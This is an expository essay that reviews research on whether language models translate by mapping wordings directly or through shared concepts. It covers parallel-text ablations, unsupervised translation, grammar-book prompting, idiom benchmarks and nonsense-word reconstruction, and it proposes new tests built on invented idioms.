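If the reference is "the students should receive a grant immediately" and the program writes "the students should receive a grant at once", six of the program's eight words match, as do five of its seven word pairs, four of its six triples and three of its five four-word runs. The BLEU score is about 68. "The students ought to get a grant straight away" is just as good a translation, but it scores zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference. Researchers reduce this problem by adding up the counts over a whole test set. Even so, BLEU measures closeness of wording, so a drop may mean that the program has lost content or only phrased it differently.

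### Thirty million accidental translations

Google's PaLM, a language model announced in 2022, translated well although nobody had deliberately given it translation examples. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) checked its training text for English mixed with any of 44 other languages. Only 1.4% of the passages mixed languages, and only 0.34% contained a sentence together with its translation. But the training text was 780 billion word pieces long, so that still came to more than 30 million translated pairs.

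The pairs were also good enough to learn from. Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary translation program on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs, and it scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 when trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection. So it is misleading to say that models like PaLM learned to translate without being shown example translations.

To find out how much the translated pairs mattered, the researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the passages that contained them. They tested translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt. Without those passages, the score of a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 12.5 to 5.1, while that of an 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Another 8-billion-parameter model, trained almost entirely on English, still scored 17.3, but of all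 44 languages, it could translate only from those written in the Latin alphabet.

The larger model may have been better at working out correspondences without translated pairs. It may also have been better at using the few pairs that the automatic filters missed, or words like "universidad" that an English reader can guess.

### Paired text and separate texts

In *Translation in the Wild*, the philosopher Yuri Balashov (2025) argues that accidental translations can't fully explain models' ability to translate. They make up a tiny part of the training text, and other material often separates a sentence from its translation. Most of the German or Chinese text in a model's training data has no English version nearby.

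Balashov therefore distinguishes two kinds of learning. In "local" learning, the model learns from a sentence and its translation when both appear in the text it processes at one time. In "global" learning, it matches separate documents. For example, an English article about climate change and a German one about "Klimawandel" will mention many of the same dates, places and causes, and a model that links the two can predict both better. Balashov suggests that each translated sentence refines links the model had already begun to form from separate documents, and that those links help it learn from the next translated sentence.

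A learner can use a translated pair from the vocabulary list to attach a new word to an existing concept, so local learning should not be equated with direct mapping, or global learning with concepts. Balashov's account describes where the links come from but leaves open what they connect.

He predicts from it that larger models should depend less on parallel text, and that models should be able to translate between pairs of languages such as Gujarati and Swahili, for which hardly any parallel text exists. The PaLM results fit the first prediction, but he already cites them in support, so they are not an independent test. Success on the second would be weaker evidence than it seems, because each language has parallel text with English and the model could translate through English wording.

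### Training with and without mixed-language pages

Shao, Tang and colleagues published a better-controlled experiment in January 2026, in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They collected web text in English, French, German and Spanish. Documents that combined English with one of the other languages made up about 2% of the total. Of these, only 14% contained translations, such as Airbnb listings in two languages or the abstracts of French theses. Another 72% switched between languages without translating, as people do on forums, and the rest put unrelated text side by side, such as an English article with a French notice about Flash Player.

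Shao and colleagues then trained four 1.35-billion-parameter models for each of the three language pairs. The four models differed only in which mixed documents their training data included. Every test prompt contained five example translations.

| Training text | Average BLEU, six directions | Share of answers in German when asked for German |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 | 86.6% |
| No mixed documents | 9.8 | 43.6% |
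| Only the translated documents put back | 20.2 | 89.7% |
| Only the language-switching documents put back | 12.4 | 45.2% |

(The scores they print for the separate directions average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8 in the last three rows, which doesn't change the picture.)

Translated documents are roughly 0.3% of the whole collection, and they account for nearly all the difference. Part of the collapse was a failure to do the task at all. Asked for German, the model without mixed documents mostly gave back English. When it did write German, it scored 7.7, against 17.4 for the model that had read everything. (A caption in the paper gives 18.5 and 25.1 instead, so the size of this gap is uncertain.)

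The errors are more informative than the scores. Shao and colleagues read 100 of the German answers and found that they usually preserved who did what but dropped details. One answer left out "immediately" when translating "The students should receive a grant immediately". Another translated "kids" as "Familie" (family) in "He's a hero to his kids and his wife".

They also compared the models' internal states for 3,000 sentences and their translations, checking how often a sentence's state was closer to that of its own translation than to any other. At layer 12 of 24, this happened 93.7% of the time in models trained on everything and 92.5% in models trained without mixed documents. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7% to 55.1%, and at layer 6 it fell from 40.7% to 19.7%.

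Someone who favours direct mapping can point out that a very small amount of parallel text accounts for more than half the translation score. Language-switching documents also use both languages in related contexts, but they restored little of that score, perhaps because the model needed training text that matched the forms directly.

But direct mapping doesn't explain why whole sentences still match at 92.5% when the model has read almost no translations. And "Familie" for "kids" is a wrong word from the right area of meaning, like the learner's "caballo" for "donkey". I think more of the results fit a reading in which models form a rough shared code from separate texts, and learn the exact words and how to respond to a translation request from parallel text. However, news sentences in these languages share names, numbers and look-alike words, which make matching easier. And a match between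 internal states doesn't show that the model uses that match to translate.

Shao and colleagues also conclude that understanding across languages survives without mixed documents, but their evidence for this is weaker. Most of the benchmarks they call cross-lingual pose each question in a single language, so a model that stored its knowledge separately for each language would do just as well. Some scores are also so close to guessing that the models may never have had the ability being tested, in which case the scores can't show that it survived. On four-option science questions in German, where guessing gives 25%, the models got 22.9% right with the mixed documents and 24.1% without.

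Two of their tests cross languages. In one, the question is in one language and the passage and answer are in another. Without mixed documents, the average score on this test rose from 21.7 to 23.2, while the score on the other, which requires an answer in a different language from the passage, fell from 30.4 to 27.5. These tests are better evidence of transfer between languages, although short answers are often names or dates. All the models were small, and all four languages use the Latin alphabet. Nobody has repeated the experiment on a model close to the size of those in current use.

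### When the parallel text runs out

In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) varied where the parallel text appeared in training. Their 1.1-billion-parameter models were trained mostly on English text, plus English sentences with their Chinese and Indonesian translations. The model scored 22.0 from English into Indonesian when each sentence stood next to its translation, but only 2.0 when the same sentences were shuffled apart. The loss was smaller for translation into English, from 27.5 to 14.7.

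Some models saw translation pairs in only one direction, at the end of training. The one trained from English to Indonesian scored 44.2 in that direction and 0.07 in reverse, which is worse than a model trained without parallel text. Yet it answered common-sense questions in both languages about as well as a model trained in every direction, so it could still handle both languages and had lost only the ability to translate from Indonesian to English. This is the clearest sign of direct mapping in any of these experiments, because a model that translates through concepts shared by both languages should be able to translate in either direction. But the reversed prompts often produced nonsense, so the model may have stopped responding sensibly to any prompt in an unfamiliar order.

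When the translation pairs came at the start of training, the model became able to translate into Chinese, then lost the ability completely after the pairs ran out. It may have only memorised the pairs, or it may have forgotten Chinese altogether, along with any concepts attached to it, because Chinese made up only 0.12% of the text that followed.

An October 2026 experiment helps to separate these explanations. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first trained models on English documents, each joined to its machine translation into French, then continued with the same kind of English and French documents in random order. Translation improved at every measurement after the pairing stopped. After 120 billion word pieces, these models scored 34.0, while models trained on the documents separately throughout scored 19.3. The ability to translate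 does not have to fade when the pairs stop, provided the model keeps training on both languages.

The models that never saw paired documents eventually reached about 22 BLEU, which is good support for Balashov's global learning. But the data were favourable, because every French document had an English original somewhere in the collection and machine translation tends to keep the order and structure of the original. The two sets of texts therefore matched far more closely than independent articles on the same subject would.

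Huang and colleagues also report results that show how a single score can mislead. The models trained only on joined documents scored 0.24 after 80 billion word pieces and 14.2 after 120 billion. The models probably went through a period of answering in the wrong way, since they are unlikely to have lost their French and regained it.

### Copying comes before translating

In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) saved 200 versions of one model as it trained on nine languages. They did not deliberately add parallel text to the training data. They showed each version five examples, then asked it to translate single words.

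At first the model mainly copied. At the peak, 56% of its answers repeated a word from the examples or the word it had to translate. Copying sometimes gave a correct answer. For example, the Spanish "incorrectamente" is also correct Portuguese. But it also led to errors. The model translated the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French as "irréparable", keeping the first three letters and completing them into a real French word. Only after about 11 billion word pieces of training did the model first translate correctly between words with no spelling in common. By the end of the run it got 32% of the words right.

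They then built hybrids that joined the middle layers of an earlier version to the first and last layers of the final one. A hybrid with middle layers from about halfway through training reached 90% of the final model's score. So the middle layers, where Körner and colleagues expect to find a representation shared between languages, had largely formed before the rest of the model could make full use of them.

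The model therefore began by copying forms and later learned something more general, though it still copied where that worked. Scores on related languages reflect both, so a test for concepts should use translation pairs with dissimilar spellings. The experiment tested only single words, and the training data still contained a little accidental parallel text.

### Translation with no parallel text

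In 2018, Mikel Artetxe and colleagues and, separately, Guillaume Lample and colleagues built programs that learned to translate without any sentences paired with their translations.

1. Give every word in each language a list of numbers based on the words that tend to surround it. "Monday" ends up close to "Tuesday", and "lundi" close to "mardi".
2. Treat the words of each language as a cloud of points, and rotate one cloud until its shape fits the other. If "lundi" lands beside "Monday", the program has an entry for a rough dictionary.
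3. Use the dictionary to turn real French sentences into bad English, and train the program to recover the French from the bad English. Do the same in the other direction, and repeat as the translations improve.

Later that year Lample's group reported 28.1 BLEU between English and French. Direct mapping learned from human translations can't explain that result. The program relied on words in the two languages standing in similar relations to one another, the kind of shared regularity that Weaver's picture of the basement suggests. (Researchers have since lined up separately trained language models in a similar way.) But the third step produces parallel text, and the finished program trains on it. The program could therefore learn which forms go together without human translations and still translate by direct mapping afterwards.

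Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found in 2018 that the method failed to match words for language pairs such as English and Estonian, and did badly when the two collections of text covered different subjects.

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* examines when unsupervised translation is possible in principle, with sperm whale calls as the motivating case. Its mathematical analysis suggests that accuracy depends on how complex the source language is and how much common ground the two languages share. Greater complexity helps because it leaves fewer ways to match the languages incorrectly.

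### Two invented languages

An engineering student proposed a purer version of the test in a forum post, *Testing “True” Language Understanding in LLMs*. The tester invents two languages for the same small set of concepts, so that a red circle is "zix-kol" in one and "nare-tup" in the other. The tester then trains a model on both languages without showing it any translations, and asks it to translate. The student argued that if the model can do this, it must have gone from the first language to the concept and from there to the second.

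With such a small set of concepts, the texts may use the words for red and blue in just the same ways. Even a brilliant human linguist with only those texts would then have to guess whether "zix" means red or blue. The languages need to cover enough subjects for each word to have its own pattern of use, so that the word for red appears with the words for blood and sunsets. But a model could then succeed by matching those patterns, as the 2018 programs did, which would reopen the argument over whether such patterns amount to concepts.

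One reply to the post said that Google had already done this with a system that translated between languages without direct examples. But that system had trained on other pairs, so it might translate from Portuguese to Spanish after training on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish. Translating without parallel text for one pair of languages is much easier than translating without any parallel text at all.

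The closest experiment to the student's used toy languages that describe moves in the board game Othello. Balashov recounts that small models trained on several of these languages separately did not develop a common representation of them. They did much better when the languages shared a few words, which served as anchors. Real languages share many anchors, including names, numerals and borrowed words.

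Existing invented languages give a similar impression. *ConlangBench* (2026) tested how well open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, translated English sentences such as "A woman is reading." Translations into Interlingua, whose inventors drew its vocabulary from words common to European languages, improved steadily with model size, while smaller models drifted into Latin or French. Klingon's vocabulary has no such basis, and none of the models produced a meaningful sentence in it. A version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters just repeated "qap'". Resemblance to languages they had learned evidently helped the models a lot. The lack of resemblance would hinder a person learning Klingon too, so the failures reflect how much of the language the models had learned and are little evidence about whether they have concepts.

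### One grammar book

A model might also learn a language from a description of it. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2024), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested this by putting a grammar of Kalamang, a Papuan language that barely appears online, into the prompt and asking models to translate. If a model read in English how Kalamang marks the object of a verb and then marked objects correctly in its own Kalamang sentences, it would have applied what it read to a new task and a new language, which is abstraction in the full sense.

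But a grammar book also contains hundreds of example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the two kinds of material and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, then a current model. They scored the translations with chrF++, which resembles BLEU but also counts matching runs of letters.

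| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples take up less than a fifth of the book. They worked as well alone as the whole book did for translating into English. The whole book worked better for translating into Kalamang, but its advantage shrank to 0.7 points when the example sentences came with word-by-word glosses. A small translation program trained on the same sentences came within 0.2 points of Gemini given the book. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that models make effective use of grammatical explanations for translation.

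That conclusion is a little too strong, since explanations alone doubled the scores, perhaps because they mention many Kalamang words. But the explanations added almost nothing once the model had good examples. *Back to School* (2024) reports similar results for other languages. Adding a grammar to the example sentences lowered the score from 28.1 to 26.5 for Chokwe and from 25.5 to 24.1 for Dinka, and raised it from 25.2 to 25.7 for Gitksan.

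Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a 100,000-word grammar book is hard for anyone to use. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes a more promising method. The model gets dictionary entries, up to five sentence pairs with similar words and one relevant passage of grammar, and has to reason step by step before translating. To show abstraction, such an experiment would also have to change the rule in the passage and check that the translation changes with it.

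### Models whose training text is secret

None of the leading companies publishes the full training text of its models, so outsiders can't count the translations in it or remove them and retrain. Scores on languages with little text online can't replace this check. *M-GATE* (2026) compared 53 models and found rapid recent progress in these languages, which could come from better generalisation or from companies adding more translations to the training text, many of them perhaps machine-made. Most of the models were also near chance at spotting grammatical errors, so a model's fluency in a language is a poor guide to how well it has learned the grammar.

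Researchers can at least use material that no model has read. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) used a 373-page grammar of Kanuri, a West African language, that nobody had digitised. This keeps the book out of the training text but not the language, because other Kanuri text is online. For well-documented languages, where every common word has appeared beside its translation many times, a tester can instead write sentences in which translating each word in the usual way gives the wrong result.

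## Test wording that cannot be carried over word for word

The best-known sentence of this kind is "The box was in the pen," from Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). It describes where a boy called Little John found his lost toy box. English readers take "pen" to mean a playpen, so a French translator would write "parc", not "stylo". Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could make that choice.

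Bar-Hillel argued that readers can choose the right meaning of "pen" because they know how big things are. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen, and dictionaries don't mention this. When colleagues suggested giving the machine such facts, he replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and endlessly many similar facts. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

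Current chatbots get the sentence right. The Universe of Discourse's blog post *Language models imply world models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude read "pen" as a playpen or an animal pen because a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. The blogger suspected that Claude had read about the example in training, so he or she tried "what suit was the king", which Claude took to be about playing cards. When the blogger replaced "suit" with "color", Claude took the king to be a chess piece. When asked what would follow if the sentence came from German, Claude went back to cards, because German uses "Farbe" for both a colour and a suit. Claude's judgement was uneven, since it also accepted "what soot was the king" as plausible English.

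That was one informal chat, but larger studies have also found that models have improved at this. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) recounts that conventional translation programs failed on 40–50% of a set of sentences with ambiguous words in 2022. A year later, very large language models resolved most such sentences correctly.

### Sentences that stored pairs get wrong

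Bar-Hillel's story would be a weak test today even if nobody had heard of it. "Toy" and "Little John" probably occur near playpens more often than near fountain pens, so a program could choose "parc" by counting neighbouring words, without comparing sizes. Bar-Hillel also mentions a pair of sentences that makes a better test, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". Both contain the same words, so a program that only checks which words occur together will translate "pen" the same way in each.

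Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, proposed building tests from such pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A French translator has to write "il" for the trophy and "elle" for the suitcase ("la valise"), so the translation shows which object the system picked. Word associations don't help, because people don't call trophies large or suitcases small noticeably more often than the reverse. This pair is now famous too, so a tester needs new ones, such as a sledge that won't fit into a van because it is too long or too short.

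Well-known idioms are poor test items because a program can store their translations, just as it stores "bonjour" for "good morning". A word-for-word French translation of "he kicked the bucket" would be nonsense, but dictionaries and parallel text pair the idiom with "casser sa pipe" (to break one's pipe).

Changing a word inside the idiom doesn't always help, because some idioms are patterns with an open slot. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) analyses "catch a bug" this way. A person can catch a stomach bug and fall ill, or catch the bug for a subject and become enthusiastic about it. A program that has learned the pattern can translate "she caught the beekeeping bug" without having seen that phrase before.

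### What recent models still miss

For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) invited people to submit short texts that translation programs get wrong. They collected 3,456 examples in 109 languages, each with a correct human translation and rules for checking the crucial point. One closely resembles Bar-Hillel's sentence: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" as the Czech word "sestry", which implies women.

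On the 911 examples that the researchers selected for evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied all the rules about 40% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol about a third of the time and Google Translate about 2%. These scores don't measure how well the programs handle everyday translation, because contributors could submit an example only if at most two of about ten programs got it right.

In a follow-up experiment, showing a group of models the rules before they translated raised their average pass rate from 7.3% to 89.8%. Having them write their own rules first raised it to only 13.0%. Some rules give away the answer, for example by stating that "babka" means a pastry in this text. Even so, the models could usually produce a suitable translation once they knew where the difficulty lay, but they rarely found it themselves.

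People also miss such points. Bilingual raters scored the human translations at 81 out of 100 and Gemini's at 77 without the rules, but at 91 and 68 when they had the rules in front of them.

So a model that writes "sestry" may still have inferred that the nurses are men. A tester could check by asking the same model for the nurses' sex. If it answers correctly and still writes "sestry", it can draw the inference but doesn't use it when translating, and a stored link from "nurse" to "sestra" has determined the word instead.

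### Three different skills with idioms

Someone may know that "kick the bucket" means to die but not know how to say it idiomatically in French. The same person may also misread a sentence about a farmer who literally kicks a bucket. Knowing the meaning, finding an equivalent and noticing a literal use are different skills, and a single score for "idiom understanding" can hide a failure in any of them.

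Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, distinguished knowing what an idiom means from recognizing whether it is used figuratively or literally. Native speakers collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, including Chinese, Russian, Yoruba and Minangkabau. They wrote new sentences that used each idiom figuratively and, where possible, literally. GPT-5 drafted matching conversations, which the native speakers corrected or rewrote. Nine models then chose the meaning of the phrase from four options, which always included its figurative and literal meanings.

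With no context at all, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right figurative meaning for 95% of the idioms and GPT-5.2 for 89%. Noticing a literal use was much harder. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, the languages with the most text online, the results were:

| Model | Phrase used figuratively | Phrase used literally |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0% | 35.2% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.4% | 67.0% |

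Gemini chose the figurative meaning of idioms 79 percentage points more often than the literal one when asked what they meant without a surrounding sentence. Mixtral, an older and weaker model, had almost no preference and was the best of the nine models at literal uses. A strong stored link between a phrase and its usual meaning would produce this pattern. Such a link helps when the usual meaning is correct but causes errors when the context calls for another.

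The question "What does the phrase mean?" may push models towards the dictionary meaning. Some of the literal options also fitted the conversations better than the sentences. But native speakers of nine of the languages got 94% right on a sample of the same test, while the best commercial model for each language averaged 81%. In Russian, the people scored 99% and the best commercial model 65%. Conversations raised the models' average from 54% to 59%, probably because they contain more clues.

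A high score on literal uses can mislead too. In *IdiomX*, Sharara and Abi Akl (2026) trained several programs to label phrases as literal or figurative, using a large collection of mostly machine-written examples. The simplest looked only at which words a sentence contained, not their order, and was right 86.5% of the time. Words like "illness" and "yard" are evidently enough to classify most uses of "kicked the bucket". The best of the larger programs reached 92.6%, yet it mislabeled "He kicked the bucket lightly to move it aside" as figurative.

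### Finding an equivalent, or inventing one

*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) gave six models 200 English expressions and asked for a Persian idiom or proverb with the same meaning. GPT-4.1 found one 65% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60% and Qwen3-235B 4.5%. When given only a definition in Persian, GPT-4.1 produced a fitting expression for about 60% of 200 items. When asked for a phrase about people who think themselves superior, one model offered "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian saying.

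Most of the failed translations were expressions that don't exist in Persian. Hosseini and colleagues counted word-for-word renderings and invented expressions together, although the two suggest different things. Direct mapping predicts word-for-word renderings. An invented proverb that makes the right point would show that the model represented the meaning but lacked the Persian saying.

The models also judged 200 fake expressions, such as "The sun won't stay behind the clouds", which alters a real proverb about the moon. One form of the question asked whether the expression was real, and the other asked whether it was fake. GPT-4.1 accepted 7.5% of the fakes under one form and 21.5% under the other, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 3.5% and 63%. A model that tends to answer "no" to everything would do well on the first question and badly on the second. The test also contained no genuine expressions,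 so a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The results are therefore weak evidence that any of these models can tell a real proverb from an invented one.

R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026) compared producing a translation with recognising one in *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*. Darija, the Arabic dialect of Morocco, has little text online, and its idioms rarely work in English when translated literally. For instance, someone with "dough in his belly" is hiding something. Nineteen systems translated 423 expressions in isolation and 1,801 sentences, most of which contained one of those expressions. On a five-point scale for preserving meaning, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.1 without context and 3.8 with it, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.0 and 3.7. Another model gave these ratings, but they agreed well with those of three native speakers.

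In the recognition test, 16 of the systems chose between a literal and a figurative translation, so guessing would give 50%. On the isolated expressions, GPT-4.1 scored 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 39%. After six worked examples, they scored 96% and 97%. Six examples can't teach hundreds of idioms, so the models must have learned most of the meanings in training and misinterpreted which kind of translation the researchers wanted. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 45% to 50% with the examples, and several weaker models also ended up at almost exactly 50%. They may have given the same letter every time.

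None of these three studies covers the newest models. Almheiri and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Hosseini and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and R'baiti and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in July 2026. Zouhar and colleagues collected a test set that includes many idioms. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed most of it, but its contributors were looking for examples that models would fail. We still don't know how often the latest models misread an ordinary new idiom.

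### How second-language speakers read idioms

People reading a second language tend to err in the opposite direction from the models. In 2006 Anna Cieślicka tested Polish speakers who were fluent in English and knew the idioms. They heard sentences that used the idioms figuratively, then had to recognise written words. A phrase like "bury the hatchet" helped them recognise "axe" more than it helped them recognise "forgive", so the literal meaning seems to have come to mind more strongly even when it was irrelevant.

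In a 2011 eye-tracking study, Siyanova-Chanturia, Conklin and Schmitt found that native speakers of English read idioms faster than new phrases, as one would expect if they had stored the idioms whole. Second-language readers didn't read idioms any faster than new phrases, and they took longer over figurative uses than over literal ones. They appear to build the literal meaning from the individual words and then work out that the writer meant something else.

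Second-language speakers also carry stored phrases over from their first language. Carrol and Conklin reported in 2014 that Chinese speakers recognised the English word "feet" unusually quickly after "draw a snake and add", because a Chinese idiom about spoiling something with needless additions ends that way. They had probably never seen those English words together. These speakers certainly have the concept, so finding a similar link between wordings in a model wouldn't show that the model lacks the concept.

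The models' tendency to read idioms figuratively therefore makes them look more like native speakers than learners. Native speakers also think of a familiar idiom's usual meaning quickly, but they drop that meaning when the farmer's bucket turns out to be real, which Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed to do.

### Passages made of nonsense words

A tester can go further and remove the words that a system could have stored. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in English passages with made-up strings. They kept the word order, endings such as "-ed", and small words like "the" and "if", and asked language models to translate the result into normal English. Each answer could be compared with the original passage, which was not possible with Hofstadter's fake Swedish because it had no original.

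One passage explained that federal law in the United States overrides state law. The version with nonsense words began "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol", and Gemini 2.5 Pro restored nearly all of the argument from it, though it used cigarette warnings as the example where the original used medical device labels. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well on a version that had BLANK in place of every missing word.

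The legal passage came from a published paper, so the models may have been trained on it. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas therefore also used texts that were only hours or days old. One was a sports report in which a player had made "88 receptions for 884 yards", which they changed to "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the sport as American football and restored the phrase almost exactly.

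In another case, someone had asked online whether a kind of Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned the scrambled version into a question about the flavouring MSG from a Chinese grocery. When the researchers put "the Netherlands" back in place of one nonsense word, o3 wrote about smoked beef sold in a Dutch supermarket and a buyer who had searched for advice in English and Dutch, which is very close to the original.

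In another test, a model played *The Gostak*, a text adventure game written in invented vocabulary. Its first commands, such as "Inspect glauds", failed. After ten minutes it had worked out, among other things, that "dape" means a valid command.

No dictionary pairs "zawk" with "chair", so stored links between words can't explain these results. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain them with a linguistic theory that a language consists of patterns of every size. Some are single words or fixed idioms, some have a gap to fill, like "jog someone's memory", and some are as general as "someone gives someone something". A single pattern in a scrambled passage allows many readings, but all the patterns in a paragraph together allow only a few. They compare this to reading a blurred word that is illegible alone but clear in its sentence.

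They accept that this is pattern matching but deny that this makes it any less intelligent. They argue that human thinking mostly works the same way. Adults who can define an even number still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd one, and people who know that any three-sided figure is a triangle leave out the lopsided ones when they pick triangles. On this view, people achieve strict logic with the help of notation, diagrams and language itself, so saying that a model "merely" matches patterns does not distinguish it from people.

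That all thought is pattern matching is a good answer to the word "merely", but it doesn't settle whether the patterns connect wordings directly or through concepts. The single place name "the Netherlands" changed the food, the shop and the languages of the search, which suggests that the patterns connect more than wordings.

However, the errors suggest that Gemini recovered what sports reports usually say and only part of what this one said. The report called the player's earlier seasons mediocre and said he had been underpaid. Gemini's version described "steady growth" and said his team had put him on waivers, making him available to other teams. Both details are typical of sports reports, but "steady growth" reverses the original description. The authors also chose which examples to print and had not yet published their full results.

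### Changing the register

Rewriting within one language raises the same question, because parallel text exists for different registers too. Medical journals print plain-language summaries beside technical abstracts, and publishers sell Shakespeare with a modern version on the facing page. A program could learn from these to replace "commence" with "start" and split long sentences in two. Common scores for simplified text rise with shorter words or closeness to a reference version, so a rewrite can score well even if it omits an important condition.

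Good test items are again those where the usual substitution goes wrong. In a contract, "time is of the essence" means that if one side misses the deadline, the other may cancel the deal. "Time is very important" leaves out the right to cancel. A version for a six-year-old might be "If you bring it even one day late, I don't have to take it." Legal dictionaries explain the phrase, and a model could have stored that explanation, so the tester should also ask what the buyer may do when goods due on Monday arrive on Tuesday.

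Zouhar and colleagues include some items of this kind:

- An error message, "The file could not be saved. Please try again.", had to fit into fewer than 20 characters of German. The human translator wrote "Nicht gespeichert" (not saved). GPT-5.4 Mini translated the first sentence in full, at twice the permitted length.
- In a recording, a German speaker sarcastically praised someone for making a mess of things. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated it as sincere praise.
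- A classical Telugu poem, to be put into modern Telugu, described men who were afraid to go near a great bow. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that they came near and lost.

The first item can't be translated by word-by-word substitution, because the translator has to decide which part of the content matters most. The Telugu error may be due only to old spelling, so it is weaker evidence about concepts.

Slang errors are especially clear. In one French example, "mon pain", literally "my bread", means "my crush". DeepSeek V4 Pro translated it literally as "my bread". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote "my boyfriend", which is also wrong but related in meaning, like "Familie" for "kids". Dialect results are harder to interpret because dialects share most of their words with the standard language, so a system can get much of a translation right by copying.

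### A new idiom, worked through

The strongest item uses an idiom the tester has invented. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of newly coined Korean words, shows why the idiom should be new. Models had to identify how each word was formed. A definition improved their accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for words coined after their training ended, but by only 3.3 points for older words, apparently because the models kept to the interpretations they already had.

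Suppose a tester tells a model once, in English, that in her family "to move the piano" means to make up for a mistake by doing someone a favour and not mentioning the mistake. Later in the conversation she gives it two sentences that have nothing to do with families: "In March the harbour office fined the wrong crew. In April it moved the piano." She asks it to translate the second sentence into German for an official report and into Spanish for a six-year-old.

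| Version | Direct mapping predicts | Concept-mediated translation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| German, official report | "Im April ließ das Hafenamt das Klavier versetzen" (the harbour office had the piano moved) | "Im April leistete das Hafenamt mit einer Gefälligkeit Wiedergutmachung, ohne den Fehler zu erwähnen" (it made amends with a favour, without mentioning the error) |
| Spanish, for a child | "En abril movió el piano" (it moved the piano) | "En abril les hizo un favor para arreglarlo, pero no dijo nada de la multa" (it did them a favour to put things right, but said nothing about the fine) |

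She then swaps the registers, so that the official version is in Spanish and the child's version is in German. A model that works from the concept should handle all four versions.

Direct mapping could still explain a translation if the model replaced the phrase with its definition and translated that, which would take one new link and no concept of making amends. But this would probably produce stiff sentences that repeat the definition's wording in both registers, and it would fail three further checks.

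- Ask whether the crew now has a letter of apology. The answer should be that it probably doesn't, although the definition says nothing about letters.
- Add a sentence in which removal men arrive at nine and have moved the piano by noon. This time the piano should stay a piano.
- In a fresh conversation, define the phrase as passing an unpleasant job to someone else. Every version should change, although the sentence to translate is the same.

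People can take the same test, but a tester should not mistake a limited vocabulary for a failure to understand. Someone with two years of school German may fully understand what the harbour office did without knowing the word "Wiedergutmachung". If that person writes in German that the office "did something nice because of the mistake", they should get credit for conveying the idea, even though the German is poor. A tester should give a model the same credit in a language it has barely learned.

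## Teach a fact in one language and ask for it in another

In the invented-idiom test, the tester tells the model about the piano and the fine in the same conversation. In a stricter test, the model learns a fact during training from text in one language, and the tester later asks about it in another without stating it in the prompt. Researchers call success on this test "cross-lingual transfer".

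Recalling a fact in a language other than the one it was learned in requires more of a model than translation does. A translator has the original sentence and can convert it using links between wordings in the two languages. If someone asks in Portuguese about a fact that the model has read only in Finnish, the model has no Finnish sentence to convert. A model that relies on those links would have to translate the question into Finnish, answer it in Finnish and translate the answer back. It could answer directly if it had stored the fact as a concept, and then the language of the question shouldn't matter.

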